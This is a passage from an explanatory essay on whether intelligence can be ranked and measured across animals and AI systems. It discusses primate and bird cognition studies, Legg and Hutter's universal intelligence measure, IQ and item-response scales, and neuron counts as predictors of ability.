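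Macphail's hypothesis looks unlikely for primates, because it would require a hidden handicap that both holds back monkeys in the laboratory and reduces reports of their innovation and tool use in the wild. It is much harder to dismiss for comparisons between animals with very different senses, such as monkeys and rats.

### How reliable the experiments are

In their 2025 review, *Systematic mapping and bibliometric analysis of meta-analyses on animal cognition*, Mizuno, Lagisz and colleagues found 49 meta-analyses, covering at least 1,824 original studies. About half used animals, nearly always rats or mice, to learn about human minds. Few of the rest tested how cognition differs across species, and only 11 of the 49 allowed for shared ancestry in their calculations. Although the field has grown, researchers have since done little pooling of the kind that Deaner and colleagues did.

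The other review, *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings* by Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues, examined how reliable the numbers are in 28 of these papers. It estimated each effect after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of striking results to be published more often than dull ones. Based on the corrected estimates, an average original study had only a 9 percent chance of detecting the effect it tested for. When such a study got a significant result, it overstated the effect nearly eightfold on average and had about a 10 percent chance of getting the direction wrong. Of 31 pooled averages that had been significant, 18 no longer were after the correction.

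Most of these are effects of stress, sex, development and similar influences, so the figures don't directly test a ranking of species. But the experiments behind the primate ranking were often just as small. The 1932 memory tests included one chimpanzee, one gorilla and one orangutan.

Pooling studies protects the direction of a result. In the meta-analyses, the estimated risk of a significant average pointing the wrong way was only about 1 percent, even after the correction. A ranking depends only on directions, so it can be right even if the original studies exaggerated their effects a good deal. The logarithmic claim also depends on the sizes of the gaps between species, which small studies exaggerate most.

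Publication bias could still distort the ranking if journals were more willing to accept results in the expected order, with apes ahead of monkeys. Failures can also go unreported. Researchers can often publish a claim that a species has some ability once a single animal succeeds, and their reports sometimes leave out animals that never finish training. If half the members of one species drop out and the rest score 80 percent, the species will look equal to one in which every animal finished and scored 80 percent.

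Mizuno and colleagues recommend large collaborations such as ManyPrimates and ManyBirds, in which many laboratories follow the same plan, registered in advance, and report failures as well as successes. This should produce larger samples and fewer unreported results. It can't ensure that the tests are fair, because an identical procedure may suit some species better than others. Adapting the test to each animal's senses makes it fairer, but a difference in scores could then come from the adaptation.

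### Birds and other animals

Bird species show signs of the same pattern as primates. *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) describes literature searches that counted reports of innovation in hundreds of bird and primate species, along with reports of tool use, social learning and deception. These counts tend to rise together. Innovative species also cope better with changes in their environment, so the counts reflect something that matters in the animals' lives.

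Comparing birds with mammals requires a test that both can take. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues reported results from 567 animals of 36 species, including primates, other mammals and birds, on two tests of self-control. In the first, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to use the open end again instead of reaching straight for the food. In the second, the experimenter hid food several times in one place and then moved it to another in full view, and the animal had to search the new place.

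Great apes were among the best performers, and species with larger brains generally did better. This comparison was much more uniform than a collection of old experiments. However, both tasks were meant to measure self-control, so doing well on them did not show that a species was good at anything else. Macphail's objection also applies to the cylinder task, because an animal that has never seen clear plastic may bump into it without recognising it as a wall, and wild and captive animals differ in how often they meet such materials.

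In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder test to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, all members of the crow family. These birds did about as well as great apes, despite having far smaller brains. A ranking of large groups therefore depends heavily on which species represent them. Birds would rank well below apes if pigeons were the only birds included.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a broader comparison, in which hand-raised ravens took a version of the test battery that Herrmann's team had designed for chimpanzees, orangutans and young children. The ravens' scores were similar to the apes' on most physical and social tasks, but not on the spatial ones. The exact scores mean little with only eight birds, though a quirk of one apparatus would be unlikely to explain success on so many different tasks. The spatial exception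 complicates any single ranking, because where ravens place relative to apes depends on how many spatial tasks the battery contains.

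## Whether intelligence has a single order and a unit

Any ranking of species depends on which tests researchers choose. One way to avoid favouring a particular kind of mind is to include every possible test. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter worked this idea out mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts, such as an animal, a person or a program.

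### An average over every environment

An environment, for Legg and Hutter, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a maze with food at the end. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of its rewards in all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose shortest program is 5 bits long has a weight of 2^(−5), or 1/32, and each additional bit halves the weight.

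There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests already reward this preference. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to success in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

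The formula ranks simple programs sensibly. A program that acts at random scores low. One that remembers which actions have led to rewards scores higher, and it also scores higher than IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would rank. They say people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

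Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. A deeper problem is that program length depends on a "reference machine", which plays the role of a programming language. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. The first machine needs 3 bits to describe the maze and 6 for the card game, and the second needs 6 and 3. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent B 0.3 and 0.8. With the first machine, A scores 0.116 and B 0.050, but switching to the second reverses their order, with A scoring 0.039 and B 0.105.

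Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large, and called the measure "entirely subjective". They describe an environment in which one first move brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing. If this environment has 99.9 percent of the total weight, every agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. They also proved that any program, even one that does nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score for some choice of reference machine.

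Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. Ignoring them would be reasonable if anyone could say which machines are natural, but an earlier attempt to identify those failed. Requiring the machine to be simple doesn't help much, because its simplicity also has to be measured relative to some machine.

Even an ordinary reference machine gives most of the weight to trivial problems. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95 percent of the weight. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score. A genius who was careless with very simple problems would therefore score badly.

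### Tests that people and machines can both take

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a practical test for any agent, including animals and future machines. Their test starts with easy environments and moves to harder ones as the agent succeeds. The tester can stop at any time and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test excludes environments where the agent's actions don't affect its rewards. The tester may change how the problem looks and what the reward is, such as a banana for an ape, but must keep the problem itself the same.

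Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version on 20 members of a university department and on Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The player moved among three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, also moved in repeating patterns, leaving rewards and penalties behind them. The player had to work out which was which and predict where they would go. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random moves would average 0, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

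People and Q-learning both did worse when the patterns were more complex, so the test reflected some aspect of difficulty for each. But the researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that a test can work for people and for machines separately without putting them on the same scale. The comparison also favoured the machine somewhat, because they had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept the best, and because the environments were much simpler than the full theory requires.

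IQ tests have the same weakness. José Hernández-Orallo's survey *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes a program from 2003, with fewer than 1,000 lines of code, that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests. Its programmers had seen those kinds of questions beforehand and wrote a routine for each. They said the program was not intelligent.

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that when developers build a machine to pass a particular test, a high score reflects their intelligence rather than the machine's. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two chess players started with the same knowledge and reached the same strength, but one needed a thousand games and the other ten million, a test of skill would rate them equal, while Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

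Chollet's definition would also change the test of the logarithmic claim. If a program gains ten points of skill each time its practice doubles, its skill grows logarithmically, but its intelligence in Chollet's sense hasn't grown, because the program learns in the same way throughout.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computational efficiency out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it the more intelligent of the two just because its brain was smaller. A system that learns from less experience does score higher on their measure, because it collects more reward. Chollet's definition makes this kind of learning efficiency central, but applying it still requires choosing tasks and deciding how much prior knowledge each system started with.

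### Intelligence as a bundle of abilities

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the word "intelligence" can be useful without an exact definition. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he compares it to "strength". When we say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother, we mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping. One word can cover all these abilities because they usually go together. But there is no clear answer to whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, because each might win at something. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but nobody can say objectively whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

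Alexander points out that scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admission test, correlate at 0.72. The grip strengths of people's two hands correlate at 0.76, which is only slightly higher. But these are correlations among people, and they don't show that the abilities of different species go together. As evidence across species, he notes that humans beat chimpanzees, cows and fish on both parts of the SAT. But none of these animals can read the questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether chimpanzees rank above cows. He also accepts that humans don't beat chimpanzees at everything.

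His account leads to a partial order, in which some pairs of minds can be ranked and others can't. If one mind does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, it ranks higher whatever weight each task gets. If each does better on some tasks, the ranking depends on the weights.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no set of weights is better than all the others. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible one would give a very different number. They also think people choose tasks that favor humans. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nobody counts this against their general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes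 that few people would make. In their view, neither a high IQ score nor one absurd error shows much about a system's other abilities.

This is a good argument against precise totals, but it doesn't rule out a rough order. If abilities correlate strongly, most reasonable weightings give nearly the same ranking. Economists disagree about how to weight food and rent in a price index, but they can still tell when prices have doubled. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They expect weak correlations, partly because of the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have several separate kinds of intelligence. Among people, the correlations between tests are evidence against that expectation. It is more plausible for comparisons between very different animals, or between animals and machines.

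A chimpanzee would rank slightly above a raven on the test battery that both species have taken, because of the spatial tasks. Tasks based on hiding food, which ravens do in the wild, might well put the raven ahead. The two animals are close enough that the choice of tasks decides which one ranks higher.

The language model can't take the transparent cylinder test because it has no beak or hand to hold back. Researchers could describe the cylinder in words and ask where to reach, and the model would probably answer correctly. But a written answer involves no temptation to resist, so it wouldn't measure self-control. Both animals would score zero on a written exam.

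The definitions also disagree about these three. If we count the written problems each can solve, the model is far ahead. On Chollet's definition it could come last, because it has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while an animal can learn to use a new apparatus in a few dozen trials. But evolution shaped the animals' brains over hundreds of millions of years, and if that counts as prior knowledge, the model might rank first again. Legg and Hutter's formula would score all three, but their order would depend on the reference machine and, in practice, on how the testers translated each problem into something a crow could see and a model could read.

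### Factor analyses of AI models

A single order fits AI models much better. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance in language models' scores on a set of standard tests, about twice the share usually found in people. The single capability number that Ho and colleagues calculated from 38 tests relies on the same regularity.

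In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted the results better than one. As with chimpanzees, whether a general factor appears can depend on the choice of method and tasks.

The large common factor is not very surprising, because these samples run from small models to huge ones, and a model with more parameters and more training does better at nearly everything. A sample of people aged 2 to 20 would also have a very large general factor, mostly reflecting age. Many of the tested models are also modified versions of the same few originals, so a sample of 591 models contains far fewer than 591 independent cases. Analyzing models of the same size and date would be a harder test for a general factor.

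A general factor among AI models does not put them on the human scale either. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) warns that a test may not measure the same ability in an AI system as in a person, even if the system learned from human writing. For example, people with quick reactions tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests, but a computer's reaction time depends mainly on its hardware.

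### What rescaling does to a curve

Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that describing intelligence as growing exponentially assumes that it has a single order. The description also requires an interval scale, which has equal steps. An ordinal scale shows only which of two things has more, so its scores can be changed in any way that keeps the order. On an interval scale such as Celsius, one can change the zero and the size of the degree, but a difference of ten degrees must be the same amount everywhere on the scale.

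The table gives three sets of invented scores for the same four animals, whose inputs are 1, 2, 4 and 8 units.

| Scores of the four animals | How the score is worked out | Growth with the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Place in the ranking | Logarithmic |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | Doubles with each place | Linear |
| 2, 4, 16, 256 | Squares with each place | Exponential |

All three rows have the animals in the same order. If the tests establish only that order, no experiment with these animals can show which row is right, and the logarithmic claim is neither true nor false.

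Claims about jumps also depend on the scale. Scores of 10, 20, 30 and 90 seem to show a jump at the last animal, but rescoring the animals as 10, 20, 30 and 40 keeps their order and removes the jump. Two kinds of finding hold under any rescaling that preserves order. If further input brings no improvement, the curve stays flat. If an animal with twice the neurons does only as well as one with more schooling, their scores stay equal. Researchers can therefore say how much input it takes to get from one level of performance to another, even when they can't say how far apart the levels are.

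### What an IQ point stands for

IQ is an ordinal score that looks like an interval one. Test makers rank people by their results and then map the ranks onto a bell curve. The steps from 100 to 115, 130 and 145 are equal because the test makers chose that curve. They could have chosen a lopsided curve, with the average still at 100, on which people who now score 115, 130 and 145 would score 116, 135 and 157, making each gap larger than the one before.

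In the 2011 LessWrong exchange, Gwern Branwen suggested that on an absolute scale of intelligence, if there were one, each additional IQ point would stand for less real ability than the last. If so, even a steady rise in IQ would hide diminishing returns.

Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, asked in what sense this was true. He noted that high IQ scores become rarer by a growing factor with each additional point. About 1 person in 6 reaches 115, 1 in 44 reaches 130, 1 in 740 reaches 145 and 1 in 32,000 reaches 160. He also cited long-term studies of gifted children in which higher scores were still associated with higher earnings and more patents.

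Branwen replied that at the top of the scale, each point corresponds to fewer additional correct answers. He also mentioned matrix tests, in which people complete a pattern of shapes. A computer can generate these puzzles by combining simple rules, and the scores still follow a bell curve although the number of rules only goes up steadily. He added that the studies of gifted children showed that higher scores continued to matter, but not that each point mattered as much as the one before.

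Rarity can't show whether IQ points are equal, because very tall people also become rarer by a growing factor with each additional centimetre, even though centimetres are equal. Correct answers don't work as a unit either, because a test maker can increase the number of answers per point at the top by adding hard questions. Counting the rules in a puzzle is more promising, but a puzzle with six rules may be much more than twice as hard as one with three, since the test-taker has to keep track of how they interact. Branwen was right that nothing guarantees equal IQ points, but his claim that the points shrink needs a unit of ability that neither of them had. Any estimate of how many IQ points an AI system gains for each tenfold increase in computing power also lacks such a unit.

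### Units based on the odds of success

Item response theory, which many modern tests use, offers a better candidate for a unit. It estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from who answered what. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and e is about 2.72. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. One unit more ability makes it 73 percent, and two units 88 percent. Each unit multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.72, on every question and at every level of ability. Differences between abilities therefore correspond to something researchers can observe. More elaborate versions let some questions separate people more sharply than others.

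Chess's Elo ratings use nearly the same formula, with an opponent in place of the question. A player with a 200-point lead should score about 76 percent of the points, and one with a 400-point lead about 91 percent, or odds of ten to one. The scale can be tested because leads should add up. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A should score about 91 percent against C. If C regularly beats A instead, as can happen when each player's style suits one opponent and not another, no set of ratings can fit all three results.

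The unit also depends on the format of the contest. If players meet in best-of-three matches instead of single games, and there are no draws, a player who wins 76 percent of games wins 85 percent of matches, so a lead of 200 points becomes about 308. A lead of 400 becomes about 649, more than twice 308. Gaps that add up in single games therefore don't quite add up in matches, although the players' skill hasn't changed.

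These models also can't determine whether ability grows as a logarithm or a power law. The Rasch model can be rewritten with ability as A = e^θ and difficulty as B = e^b, which makes the chance of success A ÷ (A + B). The two versions give identical predictions for every question, so no test result can favour one over the other. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds one unit to θ. Ability then grows logarithmically if measured by θ, but if measured by A it follows a power law with increasing returns, because each doubling multiplies A by about 2.72. Item response theory can show that two steps in ability change the odds of success by the same factor, but calling them equal amounts of intelligence is a further decision.

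The capability number from Ho and colleagues comes from a similar model and has the same ambiguity, because one could equally well measure ability by task length itself.

### Extending the scale across species

Putting several species on one scale would require them to share some questions, and the relative difficulty of those questions would have to be the same for each species. The invented learning-set scores for monkeys and rats don't meet this requirement. With lucky guesses excluded, the monkeys' odds of success are 4.6 times the rats' for objects that differ in appearance. For smells, the rats' odds are 3.8 times the monkeys', so no single difference in ability fits both results.

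Researchers could still try to connect species through a chain of shared tasks. Crows and chimpanzees can be given some of the same tasks, chimpanzees and toddlers can be given others, and older children can link toddlers to adults. Each link would need tasks that neither group always passes or always fails. The link between chimpanzees and toddlers looks weak. Herrmann's team found different factors in the two groups, so a given task may not have drawn on the same abilities in both.

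*AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023), a position paper, argues that AI systems behave uniformly enough for item response theory to work on them as it does on people, whose minds are similar because their brains are. That would justify a scale for AI systems, but not one shared with people, because the two groups could each be uniform in different ways.

Difficulty is also relative in these models, which estimate it from how many members of a particular group succeed. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure it from the task alone. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how much each question demands of various general capabilities, then rates AI systems by the levels of demand they can handle. The ratings don't change when better systems arrive, and they help predict how a system will do on new tasks. But each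 system gets a separate level for each capability, and combining these into a single number would again require choosing weights.

*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) proposes measuring the intelligence of any system in units of information, or relative to the difficulty of its goals. Hernández-Orallo had already built a test of this general kind in the late 1990s, the C-test, in which people continue series of letters. The complexity of each series combines the length of the shortest program that produces it with the logarithm of the program's running time. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. People did worse on the more complex series, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. Later, the small program that did well on IQ tests cast doubt on the C-test as a measure of general intelligence in machines.

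A unit of complexity would not depend on who took the test, but it would build a logarithm into the answer. A machine that tries one program after another takes about twice as long for each additional unit of complexity, so each doubling of its computing power raises its score by the same amount. If the difficulty of the same problems were measured in search steps, the machine's ability would be proportional to its computing power.

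## Brain size and neuron number as the underlying quantity

Even a rough ranking of species by intelligence can help identify what produces it, because a good candidate should put species in about the same order as the tests do. Researchers have mostly compared three candidates: the size of the whole brain, its size relative to the body, and the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain.

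### Brain size, with and without the body

Larger animals have larger brains, and biologists long assumed that much of the extra tissue just runs the larger body. A cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows don't seem any smarter. The usual correction is the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass one would expect for its body:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (k × body mass^a)

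Researchers get k and a by fitting a line to many species. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* gives the exponent a as about 3/4. At that exponent, a muskrat, which weighs 16 times as much as a mouse, should have a brain 8 times as large, and it does. Humans have an EQ of 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5.

EQ puts humans first, but it also puts capuchin monkeys above great apes, even though the apes do better on tests. The exponent is part of the problem. A gorilla weighs roughly 40 times as much as a capuchin and has a brain roughly 7 times as large. With an exponent of 3/4, the gorilla's brain should be about 16 times as large, so its EQ is less than half the capuchin's.

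*A farewell to EQ* proposes an exponent of only about 0.27, estimated from primates whose males are much heavier than females. If the sexes are equally intelligent, any difference in their brain size must serve the body. With this exponent, the gorilla's expected brain size for its body is only 2.7 times the capuchin's, so the gorilla scores 2.6 times as high as the capuchin. The new measure also fits the results of cognitive tests better than EQ does.

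In 2007 Deaner, van Schaik and two colleagues compared eight measures of brain size with their laboratory ranking of primates. Grand Valley State University's summary, *Bigger Is Smarter!*, reports that the sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, predicted the ranking well, but the measures that controlled for body size did not. Absolute brain size was again the better predictor in the self-control tests by MacLean et al.

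Relative brain size was at a disadvantage in these comparisons and could predict poorly even if it mattered. According to *Whatever you want*, body size alone accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in brain size among primates. Correcting for body size removes that variation, so measurement errors make up a larger share of what remains. The choice of correction also affects the results, as Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000) had already found in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*.

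Deaner himself thought some correction for body size was probably necessary. Men generally have larger brains than women but don't consistently have higher IQs, and elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

### Counting neurons

Until 2005, counting the neurons in a whole brain took so long that few researchers tried. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent then found a quicker method. They dissolve the tissue into a soup in which the cell nuclei stay intact, stain the nuclei and count them in a few drops under a microscope. An antibody marks the nuclei that came from neurons. Because the soup is uniform, they can scale these counts up to the whole brain.

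The counts showed that brain size is a poor guide to neuron number across different groups of animals. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60 percent more neurons, because its neurons are larger. In primates, a brain with twice the mass has about twice as many neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, and its 86 billion neurons are about what one would expect for a primate brain of that size.

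*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and members of the crow family also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex.

### Elephants, whales and crows

The table compares the three candidates. The masses are approximate, and the raven has no EQ because the formula above is for mammals.

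| Animal | Brain mass | EQ | Neurons in the cortex or pallium (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 7 to 8 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 2 to 2.5 | 8 (estimate) |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Pilot whale | 3 kg | 2 to 3 | 37 |
| Raven | 0.014 kg | – | 1.2 |

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted the neurons in half of one male elephant's brain and doubled the result, for a total of 257 billion (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). That is three times the human number, but 97.5 percent of the neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The researchers suspect that the elephant needs them to control its trunk.

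Ranked by number of cortical neurons, the elephant falls below humans and not far below chimpanzees. This seems about right, since elephants and great apes both cooperate and recognise themselves in mirrors. But Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum as the best predictor of cognitive ability, and by that measure the elephant would be far ahead of humans. Dropping the cerebellum after seeing the elephant's count makes the elephant weaker evidence for the cortical measure than if that measure had been chosen beforehand. The cerebellum also contributes to thinking in people, so leaving it out entirely is hard to justify.

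The elephant also shows the risk of estimating the number of neurons instead of counting them. Herculano-Houzel recalls in the magazine Nautilus that her team had predicted as few as 3 billion cortical neurons from the elephant's brain size. The chimpanzee's 8 billion is also an estimate of this kind, although it is based on closer relatives.

Pilot whales are a worse problem, because they have more than twice as many cortical neurons as people. *Neurons And Intelligence*, a post on Scott Alexander's earlier blog Slate Star Codex, treats them as the main exception to a measure, cortical neuron number, that otherwise matches intuitions about which animals are smart. It quotes a review by Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, who combine neuron number with how closely neurons are packed and how fast they send signals. Whales do poorly on the last two. This could well explain the exception, but a formula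 with several factors can fit a few awkward species more easily than a single count can. Pilot whales might also be more intelligent than people assume, since nobody has given them anything like the test batteries that apes have taken.

Neuron number only partly explains why ravens match apes on many tasks. A chimpanzee's brain is nearly 30 times as heavy as a raven's, but it has only about 7 times as many neurons in its cortex as the raven has in its pallium. The match is much less surprising when we compare neurons instead of brain weight. But a sevenfold difference is still large, and judging by neuron number alone, we would expect chimpanzees to do clearly better. The raven's small, tightly packed neurons may partly make up for the difference, because signals travel shorter distances.

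*Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size* (Sol Rueda, Olkowicz and colleagues, 2022) estimated neuron numbers for 111 bird species and compared the estimates for 99 of them with a collection of more than 4,400 reports of wild birds eating new foods or finding food in new ways. Species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, even after correcting for shared ancestry and for how much people had studied each species. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which is less involved in thinking, was a weaker predictor. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, because larger bird brains have more neurons but at lower density.

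Sol Rueda and colleagues also mention a less favourable result from a comparison of apes, crows and pigeons on five kinds of task. Neuron number was a poor predictor of how well the animals could eventually do, although it might predict how fast they learned.

Neurons can also do things other than solve problems. Raccoons have about as many cortical neurons as dogs in a brain the size of a cat's, which fits their reputation for cleverness. But Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles* quotes a zoologist who cautions that raccoons are very dexterous, so many of those neurons may handle touch. Herculano-Houzel had expected predators to have more cortical neurons than their prey, but in many cases they did not.

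### The AI Impacts survey

Birds and primates have taken few of the same tests, so the research group AI Impacts asked people for their judgments instead. Its *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compared two monkey species and two parrot species. The owl monkey and grey parrot each have about 1.5 billion neurons in the whole brain, while the squirrel monkey and blue-and-yellow macaw each have just over 3 billion.

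The researchers collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild. Where possible, they removed details that would identify an animal as a bird or a primate. They then asked 83 people to rate the "cognitive complexity" of the behaviour. The raters also judged how much each kind of behaviour revealed about intelligence, and the researchers used those judgements as weights. The two animals with more neurons scored higher, and neither birds nor primates had a consistent advantage.

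This result came almost entirely from tool use. The researchers found reports of wild squirrel monkeys and macaws using tools, but none for the other two animals, so raters compared tool use with its absence. The resulting gap was more than twice as large as any other in the main survey. For finding shelter, social life and care of the young, no difference between the two monkeys or between the two parrots was statistically significant. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity, and squirrel monkeys have been studied more than the other three animals, so a lack of reports from the wild may not mean that an animal can't use tools.

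The raters were mostly paid online workers with no expertise in animals. A separate panel of six included the study's author, who knew which animal was which. AI Impacts calls the method unvalidated and suggests trying it on species whose ranking in intelligence is clearer, such as humans and chimpanzees.

The survey also matched the animals on total neurons, the measure that fails for elephants. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, while mammals have about 0.26 in the cortex for each one in the cerebellum. By these ratios, the grey parrot has about 0.85 billion neurons in its pallium, roughly twice the owl monkey's 0.44 billion in its cortex. If birds and primates really did equally well, the primates did so with fewer neurons in the region thought to matter.

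### Why published fits use logarithms

Studies of brain size usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, but mostly by convention, so the scale is little evidence for the logarithmic claim. The practice comes from research on how body parts grow with body size. If brain mass Y follows a power law in body size X, Y = k × X^a, taking logarithms of both sides gives log Y = a × log X + log k. *The Human Brain Evolving* explains that this turns the curve into a straight line, which is easy to fit. Logarithms also stop a few very large animals from dominating the result.

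Researchers often plot brain size on a logarithmic scale against body mass, and keep that scale when they replace body mass with a test score. A straight line on the new plot means that the score rises with the logarithm of brain size, but the researchers chose that relationship before looking at the scores. Deaner, MacLean, Sol Rueda and their colleagues tested which measure of the brain predicts best, without testing which curve fits best. Deaner's team also started from rankings, which can't establish the shape of a curve.

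AI Impacts analysed laboratory tests of primates and found that performance differed reliably only when neuron numbers differed by about a factor of two or more. If the same ratio applies to small-brained and large-brained primates, this is weak evidence for logarithmic returns. But noisy tests can hide smaller differences whatever the relationship between neuron number and performance. Slate Star Codex drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence, expecting the ability of brain-like AI systems to grow roughly in proportion to computing power.

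### Brain volume and IQ

Among people, researchers can compare brain size with a standard score, IQ. In 2022 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data mostly gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37.

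The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and that of adult brain volume is about 10 percent of the average. With a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain is 10 percent larger than average would be expected to score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points above average.

If returns are logarithmic, every further 10 percent adds another 3.6 points. Doubling takes 7.3 such steps, because 1.1^7.3 is about 2, and tripling takes 11.5. The table gives the results for several correlations. The correlation of 0.18 comes from a study of siblings discussed below.

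| Correlation | Points per 10 percent | Points for a doubling | Points for a threefold difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 11 | 17 |
| 0.18 | 2.7 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.24 | 3.6 | 26 | 41.5 |
| 0.37 | 5.6 | 40 | 64 |

The 10 percent figure is also approximate. Within one sex, brain volume varies somewhat less. If its standard deviation were 8 percent, a correlation of 0.24 would give 51 points instead of 41.5 for a threefold difference.

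Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees in the whole brain, but only about twice as many in the cortex, if the estimate of 8 billion for the chimpanzee cortex is right. The calculation puts chimpanzees 26 to 42 points below the average person, at an IQ of about 58 to 74. This must be too high, because most people with an IQ of 58 can hold a conversation and many can learn to read simple text, and no chimpanzee has come close to either, even when raised by people.

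Brain size may not be the main difference between the two species. Human brains may be organised differently, and people have language and learn from one another. Alternatively, returns to brain size may be steeper among apes than among people. Logarithmic returns already allow for some of this. If IQ instead rose in a straight line, by 3.6 points for each tenth of an average human brain, a chimpanzee with a third of the volume would be only 24 points below us. Returns that diminish faster than a logarithm would make the gap larger than the 42 points that logarithmic returns predict. The small predicted gap is therefore no evidence that returns grow as brains get larger, and it is compatible with returns that diminish faster than logarithmically.

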